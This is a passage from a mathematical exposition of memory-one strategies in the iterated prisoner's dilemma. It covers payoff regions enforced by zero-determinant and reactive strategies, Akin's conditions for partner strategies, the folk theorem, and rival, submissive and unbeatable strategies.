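If the payoffs change to R = 1, S = −1, T = 2 and P = 0, each player can give up 1 to give the other 2. The decomposition of the same strategy becomes α = 0, β = −1/2, γ = 0 and η = 0, so πY = 0 whatever Y does. We can check this with the three cycles. If Y always defects, Y gets 0. If Y always cooperates, Y gets 1 half the time and −1 half the time. If Y alternates, Y gets −1 in half of the rounds, 2 in a quarter and 0 in a quarter. Y averages zero in all three cycles, while X averages 0, 1.5 and 0.75, so the triangle becomes a segment.

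The difference lies in whether the two players' moves affect the payoffs separately. Let x and y be the shares of rounds in which X and Y cooperate. In the second game, πX = 2y − x and πY = 2x − y. X cooperates half as often as Y, so x = y/2, and y alone decides where the payoffs land on the line. With the standard payoffs,

πX = 1 + 4y − x − vCC and πY = 1 + 4x − y − vCC.

Y can also change the extra term vCC, the share of rounds in which both players cooperate. Against this X, a Y who cooperates in half of the rounds can make vCC zero by alternating or bring it close to 1/4 by cooperating in long runs.

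According to Chen and colleagues, reactive strategies can generally be ZD strategies only if T + S = R + P, which makes the gain from switching to defection the same whatever the other player does. Tit-for-tat is an exception because it equalizes the payoffs whether or not the condition holds. The second game meets the condition, since 2 − 1 = 1 + 0, but the standard game does not, since 5 + 0 is more than 3 + 1.

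A simulation in *Expectation-enforcing strategies* shows the same contrast for a family of strategies in which X cooperates with probability a after Y cooperates and never cooperates after Y defects. The simulation covers eleven values of a from 0 to 1, each against 10,000 random opponents. The payoffs fall on a line for every value of a in the second game, but spread over an area for most values in the standard game.

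### Why the lemma alone is not enough

For the strategy (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0), Akin's lemma requires vDC = vCC + 2vCD. Outcome shares of 1/3 for CD and 2/3 for DC satisfy this equation and would give X 10/3 and Y 5/3. But this payoff pair lies outside the triangle, because Y cannot get more than 1.5.

To produce those shares, Y would have to defect in exactly the rounds in which X cooperates, which is as impossible as matching the coin-tossing player from the previous section. The lemma alone gives a triangle with corners (1, 1), (4, 1.5) and (10/3, 5/3). The true region is only the part of this triangle where πY ≤ 1.5, and the full triangle has a third more area.

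Against the coin-tossing player, the exact region is a line, although η = 1/4 and the lemma permits a two-dimensional region. This is because half of Y's cooperative rounds end in CC. When Y cooperates in a share y of the rounds, X gets 0.5 + 3.5y and Y gets 3 − 1.5y, so the line runs from (0.5, 3) to (4, 1.5). Every player who cooperates with a fixed probability regardless of the past also enforces a line. With the standard payoffs, the slopes of these lines range from −1/4, when X always defects, to −2/3, when X always cooperates. So η = 0 guarantees a line (except for Repeat), but a few strategies with other values of η enforce one too.

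### Eleven opponents are enough

We can find the exact payoff region of any memory-one strategy from its payoffs against the sixteen memory-one opponents who never randomize, as McAvoy and Nowak do. The vectors below list Y's own move first, as before.

Five of the sixteen opponents are redundant when X's probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1. The opponent (1, 0, 0, 0) cooperates only after mutual cooperation. X eventually defects, and from then on Y defects forever, so the long-run payoffs are the same as against always defect. The opponent (0, 1, 0, 0) also ends up defecting forever. The opponents (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 1) eventually cooperate and then never stop, so their long-run payoffs are the same as those of always cooperate. The fifth, (1, 1, 0, 0), is Repeat, which behaves like always cooperate or always defect, depending on its opening move. Its average payoffs lie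 on the segment between the two.

That leaves eleven opponents, and the enforced region is the convex hull of their eleven payoff pairs, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The region therefore has at most eleven corners, and usually fewer. The region for the earlier example strategy, (0.7881, 0.8888, 0.4686, 0.0792), has six, which the table lists in order around the edge.

| Y's strategy | What Y does | πX | πY |
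|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | Always defects | 0.58 | 2.66 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | Cooperates only after mutual defection | 0.91 | 3.64 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1) | Does the opposite of X's last move | 1.25 | 3.57 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | Always cooperates | 3.62 | 2.07 |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | Plays tit-for-tat | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | Cooperates only after exploiting X | 1.24 | 2.11 |

The other five opponents, including win-stay lose-shift and a player who alternates, give payoff pairs inside this hexagon. Y does best by defecting until X also defects, then cooperating once to restart the cycle. That gives Y 3.64, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation, and leaves X with 0.91. Always defecting minimizes X's payoff, holding it to 0.58, but gives Y almost a full point less per round than Y's best strategy.

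McAvoy and Nowak also show that the list cannot be shortened in general. For each of the eleven opponents, they give payoffs and a strategy for X for which the hull of the other ten pairs is too small. But none of these examples has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, so a shorter list might be enough for social dilemmas.

The theorem also gives an exact test for lines: X enforces a linear relation if and only if all eleven pairs lie on one line. The ZD strategies pass this test, and so does the coin-tossing player. The test applies to games without discounting. For other settings, *Expectation-enforcing strategies* reports that no simple general way to determine the region is known.

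### Reacting from a probability instead of a move

X can often shrink the region further while still remembering only one round. A memory-one player reacts to its own last move and Y's. McAvoy and Nowak's "reactive learning" player uses σ, the probability with which it cooperated in the last round, in place of its own move. It computes its next probability of cooperating from σ and Y's last move (C or D), ignoring whether it actually cooperated or defected.

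One example is "learning tit-for-tat", which moves σ, X's probability of cooperating, part of the way towards Y's last move. With a learning rate r, σ becomes (1 − r)σ + r after Y cooperates and (1 − r)σ after Y defects. If σ starts at 1/2 and r is 0.2, three defections by Y lower σ to 0.256, and two cooperative moves then raise it to 0.524. Ordinary tit-for-tat would switch to full defection after one defection and back to full cooperation after one cooperative move.

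Every memory-one strategy has a matching reactive learning strategy. When X's last probability was σ, the new one is

σ·pCC + (1 − σ)·pDC after Y cooperates, and σ·pCD + (1 − σ)·pDD after Y defects.

These are the memory-one responses, averaged over the moves X might have made. For learning tit-for-tat, the matching memory-one strategy is (1, 1 − r, r, 0), the slow version of tit-for-tat discussed under Akin's lemma.

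McAvoy and Nowak prove that the region enforced by the learning strategy lies inside the region enforced by its memory-one counterpart, with or without discounting. For any opponent Y of the learner, they construct an opponent of the memory-one player that produces the same four outcome probabilities in every round. This opponent's responses may change from round to round. Any payoff pair possible against the learner is therefore also possible against the memory-one player, so if the memory-one strategy enforces a line, the learning strategy does too. For reactive strategies, the learning and memory-one versions are identical, so the triangle above does not shrink.

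The converse fails because Y can gain information from the moves of a memory-one player X. After X cooperates, Y knows which of the two sets of responses X will use next. A learner's future probabilities depend only on the starting value and on Y's own moves, so Y gains no new information from X's moves.

One of McAvoy and Nowak's examples, the memory-one strategy (0.6182, 0.9528, 0.5601, 0.0001) with the standard payoffs, shows how much this can matter. After Y exploits X, X usually cooperates again, but after mutual defection X almost never does. So Y keeps defecting until X defects, then cooperates once and starts again. Y averages about 4.35 and X about 0.43. Against the matching learner, Y has no such signal and must choose in advance how many times to defect before each cooperation. The best plan, about four or five defections, gives Y only about 2.84 and X about 1.17.

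In a game with other payoffs, a spiteful Y could push X's average below zero when X played a particular memory-one strategy, while the matching learner always averaged more than zero in simulations.

*Expectation-enforcing strategies* also examines whether X could enforce more payoff relations with a longer memory. It shows that if X can enforce a linear relation with some strategy, whatever its memory length, X can also enforce it with a reactive learning strategy that mixes between just two fixed ways of playing a round.

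## Which strategies make full cooperation the opponent's best reply?

To make steady cooperation the best choice for an opponent Y, a player X only has to ensure that Y can never average more than the reward R for mutual cooperation. X does not have to hold the payoffs on a line, as zero-determinant (ZD) strategies do. Many memory-one strategies keep Y's average at or below R, most of them without being ZD, and two inequalities identify them all.

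### Partner and mild partner strategies

Strategies in both classes are nice, meaning that X never defects first. For a memory-one strategy, this requires p0 = pCC = 1.

A mild partner strategy is a nice strategy against which Y can never average more than R. If both players use mild partner strategies, they cooperate in every round and earn R each. Neither can gain by switching, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. Hilbe and colleagues point out that, conversely, every nice strategy that supports mutual cooperation in a Nash equilibrium is a mild partner strategy.

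A partner strategy is a nice strategy against which Y can average R or more only if both players average exactly R. So if Y pushes X's average below R, Y's own average also falls below R.

On the payoff map, the horizontal line πY = 3 crosses the quadrilateral from (0.5, 3) to (3, 3). Y can reach the payoff pairs above this line only by exploiting X. The enforced region of a mild partner strategy lies on or below the line, and the region of a partner strategy touches the line only at (3, 3).

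Akin called partner strategies "good" and mild partner strategies "of Nash type". In *Good Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, he later reserved "good" for partner strategies with positive pCD and pDD. Under this narrower definition, tit-for-tat and Grim are partner strategies but not good ones.

### Akin's two conditions

Suppose that X uses a nice memory-one strategy and that there is no discounting. Compared with steady cooperation, Y gains T − R in every round in which Y exploits X, loses R − S in every round in which X exploits Y, and loses R − P in every round of mutual defection:

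πY − R = (T − R)·vCD − (R − S)·vDC − (R − P)·vDD.

With pCC = 1, Akin's lemma becomes

(1 − pCD)·vCD = pDC·vDC + pDD·vDD.

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − pCD and using the lemma to replace vCD gives

(1 − pCD)(πY − R) = −A·vDC − B·vDD,

where

A = (R − S)(1 − pCD) − (T − R)·pDC and B = (R − P)(1 − pCD) − (T − R)·pDD.

X's strategy is a partner strategy exactly when A and B are both positive, which means that

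- 1 − pCD > pDC·(T − R)/(R − S) (the DC condition), and
- 1 − pCD > pDD·(T − R)/(R − P) (the DD condition).

To show that the conditions are sufficient, suppose both hold. Then pCD is below 1, and the right side of the equation is negative unless vDC and vDD are both zero. So if Y's average payoff is at least R, both shares are zero, and by the lemma vCD is zero too. The players therefore cooperate in practically every round, and both average R.

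To show that these conditions are necessary, we need to find, for each strategy that fails one of them, an opponent who beats it. If pCD = 1, an opponent Y who always defects earns T in every round, because X keeps cooperating. If pCD is below 1, two opponents cover the remaining cases.

- When the DD condition fails, Y can always defect. X then never exploits Y, so vDC = 0, and the equation reduces to (1 − pCD)(πY − R) = −B·vDD. Since B is zero or negative, Y averages at least R.
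- When the DC condition fails, Y can open with defection and then play (0, 1, 1, 1), defecting only after mutual cooperation. X always cooperates after mutual cooperation, so the players never defect together. Now vDD = 0, and since A is zero or negative, Y again averages at least R.

Play against either opponent never settles into mutual cooperation, so the two players' payoffs add up to less than 2R and X averages less than R. The strategy is therefore not a partner. If A or B is negative, the corresponding opponent earns more than R, so the strategy is not even a mild partner. Mild partner strategies therefore satisfy the same two conditions with ≥ in place of >. The only exception is Repeat, (1, 1, 0, 0), which satisfies the weaker conditions but lets Y exploit X forever.

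The two conditions weigh what Y gains by exploiting X against what Y loses afterwards. With the standard payoffs, each exploitation earns Y 2 points more than mutual cooperation. X responds by switching to defection with probability 1 − pCD, so Y can exploit X 1/(1 − pCD) times on average before X switches. If Y then cooperates until X returns to cooperation, this takes 1/pDC rounds on average and costs Y 3 points in each. The DC condition requires that this cost exceed the gain:

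3/pDC > 2/(1 − pCD).

If Y defects until X cooperates again, the wait lasts 1/pDD rounds on average and Y loses 2 points per round relative to mutual cooperation, so the DD condition is 2/pDD > 2/(1 − pCD).

### Why two opponents are enough

Akin credits Christian Hilbe with the observation that it is enough to test a nice memory-one strategy against always defect and (0, 1, 1, 1). With pCC = 1, the lemma confines the payoffs to a triangle with one corner at (3, 3). At the second corner, the only outcomes are CD and DD, and a Y who always defects lands there. At the third, the only outcomes are CD and DC, and the opponent (0, 1, 1, 1) lands on the side between this corner and (3, 3). If both opponents earn less than 3, the second and third corners lie below the line πY = 3, and so does the whole triangle except for (3, 3).

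For example, suppose X plays generous tit-for-tat, (1, 0.1, 1, 0.1), which forgives one defection in ten. The triangle then has corners (3, 3), (0.9, 1.4) and about (2.37, 2.63). If Y always defects, the payoffs are (0.9, 1.4). If Y plays (0, 1, 1, 1), they are about (2.59, 2.76). Both opponents earn less than the 3 they would get by always cooperating.

### How forgiving can a partner be?

With the standard payoffs, the DC condition is 1 − pCD > (2/3)·pDC and the DD condition is 1 − pCD > pDD. The table applies them to several nice strategies without discounting.

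| X's strategy | 1 − pCD | (2/3)·pDC | pDD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim, (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | Partner |
| Tit-for-tat, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | Partner |
| Generous tit-for-tat, (1, 1/4, 1, 1/4) | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/4 | Partner |
| Generous tit-for-tat, (1, 1/3, 1, 1/3) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Mild partner |
| Generous tit-for-tat, (1, 2/5, 1, 2/5) | 3/5 | 2/3 | 2/5 | Neither |
| Win-stay lose-shift, (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | Mild partner |
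| Always cooperate, (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | Neither |

Generous tit-for-tat is a partner strategy as long as X forgives fewer than one defection in three. Testing X only against a Y who always defects would not reveal this limit. When X forgives two defections in five, that Y averages only 2.6, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. But a Y who plays (0, 1, 1, 1), defecting only after mutual cooperation, averages about 3.08, because X sometimes forgives the defection and otherwise punishes it for only one round.

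Win-stay lose-shift is on the boundary because of the DD condition. If Y always defects, Y averages 3, the same as by cooperating, while X averages only 0.5. The strategy becomes a partner strategy if X cooperates after mutual defection with probability 0.9 instead of 1, as in (1, 0, 0, 0.9). Unchanged, it is also a partner strategy in any game where T − R is less than R − P, for example if P is 0.5 instead of 1.

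Without discounting, X can also slow down a partner strategy by mixing it with Repeat. As with slow tit-for-tat, the mixing factor cancels, so both conditions still hold. According to Akin, the mild partner strategies and Repeat together form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two members is also in the set, and the partner strategies are the interior of this set.

### Games that may end

When δ is below 1, the game may end before Y has paid for exploiting X. Hilbe and colleagues proved the corresponding conditions in 2015. With p0 = pCC = 1, the discounted lemma becomes

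δ(1 − pCD)·vCD = (1 − δ + δ·pDC)·vDC + (1 − δ + δ·pDD)·vDD,

and the rest of the argument is the same as before. X's strategy is a partner strategy exactly when

(R − S)(1 − pCD) > (T − R)·[pDC + (1 − δ)/δ] and

(R − P)(1 − pCD) > (T − R)·[pDD + (1 − δ)/δ].

The new term (1 − δ)/δ has the same effect as extra forgiveness, because Y escapes further punishment if the game ends as well as if X returns to cooperation. It shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1. The same two opponents are still enough to test a strategy, provided that (0, 1, 1, 1) opens with defection.

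| X's strategy | DC condition | DD condition | Partner when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | δ > 2/5 | δ > 1/2 | δ > 1/2 |
| Tit-for-tat | δ > 2/3 | δ > 1/2 | δ > 2/3 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, (1, 0.1, 1, 0.1) | δ > 20/27 | δ > 5/9 | δ > 20/27 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | δ > 2/5 | Never | Never |

If Y defects once against tit-for-tat and then cooperates, Y earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3. Y gains 2 in the first round and loses 3 in the next, so defecting lowers Y's total discounted payoff when 3δ > 2.

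For win-stay lose-shift, the DD condition would require δ above 1. Without discounting, a Y who always defects averages the same payoff as under full cooperation. With discounting, Y averages more, about 3.11 at δ = 0.9, because the 5 comes before the 1 in each pair of rounds. So win-stay lose-shift is not even a mild partner in a game that may end, at least with the standard payoffs.

Discounting also limits forgiveness. Generous tit-for-tat is a partner strategy only if X forgives less than a fraction 1 − 2/(3δ) of defections, which is about 0.26 at δ = 0.9 and 1/6 at δ = 4/5. Discounting limits how slowly X can react, too. A player who follows tit-for-tat in one round in ten, and otherwise repeats their own last move, is a partner only if δ is above 20/21, which corresponds to an expected length of more than 21 rounds.

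### Why Grim sets the limit

For given payoffs and a given δ, a memory-one partner strategy exists exactly when Grim is one. Grim sets pCD, pDC and pDD to zero, so X punishes a defection immediately and forever, which makes both conditions easiest to satisfy. If Grim fails a condition, every other nice memory-one strategy fails it too. Grim satisfies both conditions when δ > (T − R)/(T − P), or 1/2 with the standard payoffs, so this is also the threshold for the whole class.

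A longer memory does not lower the threshold, because X cannot punish a defecting Y more harshly than Grim does. When δ is below 1/2, Y earns more against Grim by defecting from the start than by cooperating. The same is then true against every nice strategy, so no strategy can make full cooperation Y's best reply.

Players with more information can use different partner strategies, though. In 1980, Steven Smale proposed that players react to the running average payoffs instead of the last round. *Good Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* shows how such a player can protect a cooperative payoff when future payoffs are not discounted. X picks a line through (3, 3) with a slope above 0 and at most 1, and defects whenever the averages lie above it. A round in which X defects gives (5, 0) or (1, 1), and neither point is above the line, so the averages cannot stay above it in the long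 run. The only possible payoff pair on or below the line that gives Y at least 3 is (3, 3).

### When Y can hurt X for free

The equalizer at R shows the difference between partner and mild partner strategies most clearly. With the standard payoffs, one such strategy is (1, 1/3, 1, 2/3). Here A and B are both zero, so Y averages 3 against X, whatever Y does. If Y always defects, Y still averages 3, while X's average drops to 0.5. The enforced region is the segment of the line πY = 3 from (0.5, 3) to (3, 3), and Y has no reason to prefer either end.

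Win-stay lose-shift has the same weakness. Without discounting, its enforced region is the triangle with corners (3, 3), (0.5, 3) and (5, 0). The top side lies on the line πY = 3, so Y can give X any payoff from 0.5 to 3 while still earning 3.

Under Grim, the enforced region is the triangle with corners (3, 3), (1, 1) and (5, 0), which touches the line only at (3, 3). Y loses by defecting, but X does not always lose too. If Y plays (0, 1, 1, 1), for example, Y defects once and then cooperates in every round, while X defects forever, so X averages 5 and Y averages 0. A partner strategy therefore need not be generous. A generous ZD player never earns more than R or more than the opponent, whereas a Grim player can earn the maximum from an opponent who defects once and then always cooperates.

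Akin described Grim as a kind of nuclear option. After a single defection, both players keep defecting unless X relents and Y notices.

### The conditions in terms of α and η

Akin also gives a version of the test based on his decomposition of X's strategy. For a nice memory-one strategy other than Repeat, without discounting, the strategy is a partner strategy exactly when

α > η/(T − S) and α > η/(2R − T − S).

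The strategy is a mild partner strategy when the same inequalities hold with ≥ in place of >. The inequality containing T − S is the DD condition, and the one containing 2R − T − S is the DC condition. With the standard payoffs, the strict DD condition becomes α > η/5 and the strict DC condition becomes α > η.

For ZD strategies η is zero, so the test is α > 0. Every generous ZD strategy is therefore a partner strategy, and so is tit-for-tat. The equalizer at R has α = 0, so it is only a mild partner. A strategy that enforces a line of negative slope through (3, 3) is neither a partner nor a mild partner, because Y can earn more than 3 by pushing X's payoff below 3.

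The other examples agree with the earlier results:

- Grim has α = 1/10 and η = −1/2, so it passes.
- Win-stay lose-shift has α = −3/20 and η = −3/4, which makes α exactly η/5.
- Generous tit-for-tat with forgiveness f has α = 0.2 − 0.35f and η = f/4, and α exceeds η when f is below 1/3.

A short calculation shows why α has to exceed η. Let u = vCD + vDC be the share of lopsided rounds, in which exactly one player cooperates. Since pCC = 1, Akin's equation becomes α(πX − 3) + β(πY − 3) + ηu = 0. The players' payoffs add up to 6 − u − 4vDD, because a lopsided round costs the pair 1 point and a round of mutual defection costs it 4. If we use this to eliminate πX, we get

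(α − β)(πY − 3) = (η − α)·u − 4α·vDD.

The factor α − β is always positive for these strategies. When η is positive, lopsided rounds raise Y's payoff. But they also reduce the pair's total, and if α is greater than η, this reduction keeps Y's payoff below 3. Y's payoff reaches 3 only when there are no lopsided rounds and no mutual defection.

### Why mutual cooperation must beat taking turns

Everything above assumes that 2R > T + S, or equivalently that R − S > T − R. Compared with mutual cooperation, Y therefore loses more from being exploited for one round than it gains from exploiting X for one round. Without discounting, tit-for-tat satisfies the DC condition exactly when this inequality holds.

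Suppose instead that T = 7, so that 2R = 6 is less than T + S = 7. Against tit-for-tat, Y can alternate between defection and cooperation, and both players then average 3.5. Y would average only 3 by always cooperating, so full cooperation is no longer Y's best reply.

Hilbe and colleagues define a partner strategy as a nice strategy for X against which πX < R implies πY < R. So if Y averages at least R against a partner, X does too. When 2R > T + S, both must then earn exactly R, because the two payoffs add up to at most 2R, and reach it only if both players always cooperate. Without that condition, a strategy can meet the definition and still let Y earn more than R. With T = 7, for example, tit-for-tat gives both players equal average payoffs, so it meets the definition, but Y can earn 3.5, which is more than R = 3.

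### Did the folk theorem already show this?

Economists have questioned how new the work on payoff control was, and their doubts apply most directly to partner strategies. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states the folk theorem for games in general. It replaces P with each player's minimax value, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player. Sufficiently patient players can average any feasible payoffs above these values in some Nash equilibrium.

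In the proof, all players follow an agreed plan that produces the chosen payoffs. If one player deviates, the others hold that player to the minimax value forever. The deviator gains once and loses in every later round, so a patient player does not deviate.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if the agreed plan is to cooperate in every round, the strategy in the proof is Grim. The same method also supports unequal agreements. For instance, X could alternate between cooperating and defecting while Y always cooperates, with permanent defection as the penalty for deviating. X then averages about 4 and Y about 1.5, which is still more than the 1 Y would get from mutual defection.

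Economists already knew that partner strategies exist. Akin (2015) acknowledges this in *What You Gotta Know to Play Good in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* and notes that the proof constructs Grim. The threshold δ > (T − R)/(T − P) was also known, and Hilbe and colleagues trace it to work from 1978 and 1991. The two conditions add a complete list of the memory-one strategies that qualify as partners.

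A partner strategy must also satisfy a stricter condition than Nash equilibrium. The equalizer at R supports mutual cooperation in equilibrium but, unlike a partner strategy, does not protect X from a Y who defects without gaining from it.

Hilbe and colleagues reply that payoff control does not depend on Y's motives, but this is only partly convincing for partner strategies. The limit on Y's payoff holds whatever Y wants. But X gets R only if Y cooperates, and the reason to expect Y to cooperate is that Y wants a high payoff. A spiteful Y who always defects holds a tit-for-tat player to a long-run payoff of 1. Grim, the folk theorem's own strategy, already puts the same limit on every opponent's payoff.

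The economists' results go further in one respect. Fudenberg and Maskin were mainly interested in perfect equilibria, in which every player would also want to carry out the punishments. A partner strategy need not meet this condition. Suppose that both players use tit-for-tat and Y defects once by mistake. If X retaliates, the players take turns exploiting each other, and X averages 5/(1 + δ) from then on. If X lets the defection pass, both return to cooperation and X averages 3. Forgiving is better whenever δ is above 2/3, which is exactly when tit-for-tat is a partner strategy. Grim meets the condition, because once X has switched to permanent defection, neither player can do better than to defect.

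### Using a partner strategy in practice

To choose a partner strategy, X has to know something about Y's payoffs. *What You Gotta Know to Play Good in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* extends the two conditions to games in which the players value the outcomes differently. The values of T, R, P and S in X's conditions are then Y's. Mild partner strategies on the boundary, such as the equalizer at R, would require X to know these values exactly, so Akin considers them unusable.

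He suggests the strategy (1, ε, 1 − ε, ε), with ε small and positive. Since T − R is always smaller than R − S, this strategy satisfies the DC condition for every Y. The DD condition holds if ε is less than (R − P)/(T − P), which is 1/2 with the standard payoffs. X therefore needs only a rough idea of where Y's payoff for mutual cooperation falls between the payoffs for mutual defection and successful exploitation. The strategy can also be more forgiving than generous tit-for-tat. With ε = 0.4, X forgives two defections in five and is still a partner, because after exploiting Y, X returns to cooperation only three times in five.

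Y also has to find out which strategy X is using. X could announce it, or Y could estimate X's probabilities of cooperating from the early rounds, which don't affect the long-run average payoff. Once Y knows that X is using a partner strategy, Y's best reply is to cooperate.

But Y may also try to enforce a payoff relation. Suppose that X uses the generous ZD strategy (1, 1/8, 1, 1/4), which enforces the line πY − 3 = (πX − 3)/2, and Y uses Press and Dyson's extortionate strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0), which makes Y's gain above 1 three times X's. The two lines cross where X averages 1.4 and Y averages 2.2. If X switched to always cooperating, X would get about 1.91 and Y about 3.73, whereas if Y switched to always cooperating, both would get 3.

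In a letter to the journal Inference (2021), Akin argues that X's position is stronger because X keeps both players' payoffs below 3 by holding out, and Y can end this at any time with a gain for both. Press favours the extortioner, who can ignore X until X gives in. The partner conditions do not determine whose position is stronger, since they show only what Y should do if X will not change strategy. In this example, Y would gain 0.8 by giving in and X would gain about 0.5, so each player has a reason to wait for the other.

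## Which strategies never earn less than the opponent?

A player X who mainly wants to avoid earning less than the opponent Y can use a rival strategy, which guarantees πX ≥ πY whatever Y does. Since πX − πY = (T − S)(vDC − vCD), X then exploits Y at least as often as Y exploits X. The strategy's enforced region lies on or below the diagonal of the payoff map.

### The two conditions

Hilbe and colleagues proved that when δ is below 1, a memory-one strategy is a rival strategy if and only if

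- p0 = pDD = 0, and
- δ(pCD + pDC) ≤ 1.

The remaining probability, pCC, can take any value. As with partner strategies, two test opponents are enough to show that the conditions are necessary.

One possible opponent, Y, always defects. X can never exploit Y, so if X ever cooperates, Y gets ahead and stays ahead. X must therefore open with defection and keep defecting after mutual defection.

The other is (0, 0, 0, 1; 0), who cooperates only after mutual defection. This Y lets X exploit them once, then defects until X defects too, and starts again. After exploiting Y, X cooperates with probability pDC, and then continues to cooperate with probability pCD in each round. For each time X exploits Y, Y therefore exploits X

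δpDC + δ²pDC·pCD + δ³pDC·pCD² + … = δpDC/(1 − δpCD)

times on average, counting later rounds for less. This is at most 1 when δ(pCD + pDC) ≤ 1.

To show that the conditions are also sufficient, we use Akin's lemma. With p0 = pDD = 0, it becomes

(1 − δpCC)·vCC + (1 − δpCD)·vCD = δpDC·vDC.

Since δpDC is at most 1 − δpCD, replacing it with 1 − δpCD gives

(1 − δpCD)(vDC − vCD) ≥ (1 − δpCC)·vCC ≥ 0,

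so vDC is at least vCD against every opponent.

Discounting makes the limit on pCD + pDC easier to meet, because Y can gain only after letting X gain. If δ is 1/2 or less, every strategy meets it. Wang and Lin (2017), in *Invincible Strategies of Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the conditions for the game without discounting: pDD = 0 and pCD + pDC ≤ 1. In that game, the opening move matters only if pCD = 1, because an X who opens with cooperation would then let Y exploit them forever.

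### How friendly can a rival be?

Always defect is a rival strategy, and so are two strategies from earlier sections if X opens with defection. Press and Dyson's extortionate strategy (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0) has pCD + pDC = 10/13, and (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) has pCD + pDC = 1/2. Against the second, the possible payoffs form a triangle instead of a line, but the whole triangle lies on or below the diagonal.

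A rival can be quite forgiving. If X uses (1, 0.7, 0.2, 0), X cooperates 70% of the time after Y exploits X, but still never earns less than Y in the long run, because X cooperates only 20% of the time after exploiting Y. Against the opponent (0, 0, 0, 1), for example, X exploits Y three times for every two times that Y exploits X.

Wang and Lin entered this strategy, set to defect in the first round, in a rerun of a 2012 tournament by Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin. The strategy won 16 of its 18 matches and tied the other two, but its average payoff of 1.60 was the second lowest, above only that of always defect. A generous zero-determinant (ZD) strategy came first with 2.79, even though it lost its match against the rival.

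With the standard payoffs, the two players' average payoffs add up to at least 2, so a rival always averages at least 1. When δ is below 1, two rivals each average exactly 1, because neither will cooperate first.

### Unbeatable imitation

Economists reached a similar idea by studying imitation. In *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010), Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper describe an experiment in which people played a market game against computer programs. They easily beat every program except one that copied the opponent's move whenever the opponent had earned more in the last round. In the prisoner's dilemma, this "imitate the best" rule is (1, 0, 0, 0), the response pattern of Grim.

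A strategy is "essentially unbeatable" if, whatever the opening move, no opponent's total payoff can ever exceed its own by more than the largest payoff difference possible in a single round. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013) proved in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?* that tit-for-tat has this property in a symmetric two-player game exactly when the difference between the players' payoffs in a round can be written as f(Y's move) − f(X's move) for some function f. This is true of every symmetric game with two moves, including the prisoner's dilemma, where we can set f(D) = 5 and f(C) = 0.

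The proof uses a telescoping sum, like Akin's lemma. If X plays tit-for-tat, X repeats Y's previous move in every round after the first, so all the terms in the sum of differences cancel except f(Y's last move) − f(X's first move), which is at most 5.

With three moves, the property can fail. In rock-paper-scissors, a Y who knows that X is copying can win every round.

*Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) points out that unbeatable strategies differ from rival strategies because they must work after any opening move. For example, tit-for-tat with an opening C is unbeatable but is not a rival strategy when δ is below 1.

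If X's memory-one strategy satisfies the undiscounted rival conditions and pCD is below 1, the partial sums behind Akin's lemma show that Y's expected total lead never exceeds 5/(1 − pCD). For (1, 0.7, 0.2, 0), this is about 17 points. If X also opens with defection, Y is never ahead in expected total payoff.

### Submissive and requiting strategies

Rival and partner strategies each have a mirror image. Swapping the names of the two moves and reversing the sign of every payoff turns the standard game into one with T = 0, R = −1, P = −3 and S = −5, which is still a prisoner's dilemma. Any result about X's strategy in the new game translates back into a result about the original game.

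Rival strategies turn into submissive strategies, which guarantee πX ≤ πY. A memory-one strategy is submissive when p0 = pCC = 1 and

δ(1 − pCD) + δ(1 − pDC) ≤ 1.

Always cooperate and generous tit-for-tat are submissive, meaning they never earn more than the opponent. To check whether a strategy is submissive, it is enough to test it against an opponent who always cooperates and one who plays (0, 1, 1, 1; 1).

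Partner strategies turn into requiting strategies. These are cautious strategies, meaning that X never cooperates first, and they ensure that if X averages more than P, so does Y. Always defect is not requiting, because an opponent who always cooperates gets 0 while X gets 5. With the standard payoffs, a cautious memory-one strategy is requiting when

δ(2pDC + pCC) > 1 and δ(4pDC + pCD) > 1.

Both inequalities require X to return to cooperation often enough after exploiting Y. Y could test X by always cooperating or by playing (0, 0, 0, 1; 1). The strategy (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0) is requiting if δ is above 2/3.

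The table shows how the classes overlap.

| X's strategy | Without discounting | δ = 4/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Rival | Rival |
| (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0; 0) | Rival, requiting | Rival, requiting |
| (1/2, 0, 1/2, 0; 0) | Rival, requiting | Rival, requiting |
| Grim | Rival, partner | Partner |
| Tit-for-tat | Rival, submissive, partner | Submissive, partner |
| Generous tit-for-tat, (1, 0.1, 1, 0.1; 1) | Submissive, partner | Submissive, partner |
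| Win-stay lose-shift | Mild partner | None |
| Always cooperate | Submissive | Submissive |

### Where the ZD strategies belong

When δ is below 1, the generous ZD strategies are exactly the ZD strategies that are both submissive and partners. The two payoffs cannot add up to more than 6, so only the part of a generous line to the left of (3, 3) is possible, and there Y earns more than X. The equalizer at R is also submissive, but only a mild partner.

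Extortionate ZD strategies are the ZD strategies that are both rival and requiting, provided that 2P < T + S. To see why this condition matters, we can add up two of the probabilities of an extortionate strategy without discounting:

pCD + pDC = 1 − φ(1 − χ)(T + S − 2P).

Since φ and 1 − χ are positive, the sum is at most 1 only if T + S is at least 2P. If 2P were greater than T + S, Y could lower both payoffs below P and still earn more than X. The standard payoffs satisfy the condition, since 2P = 2 and T + S = 5.

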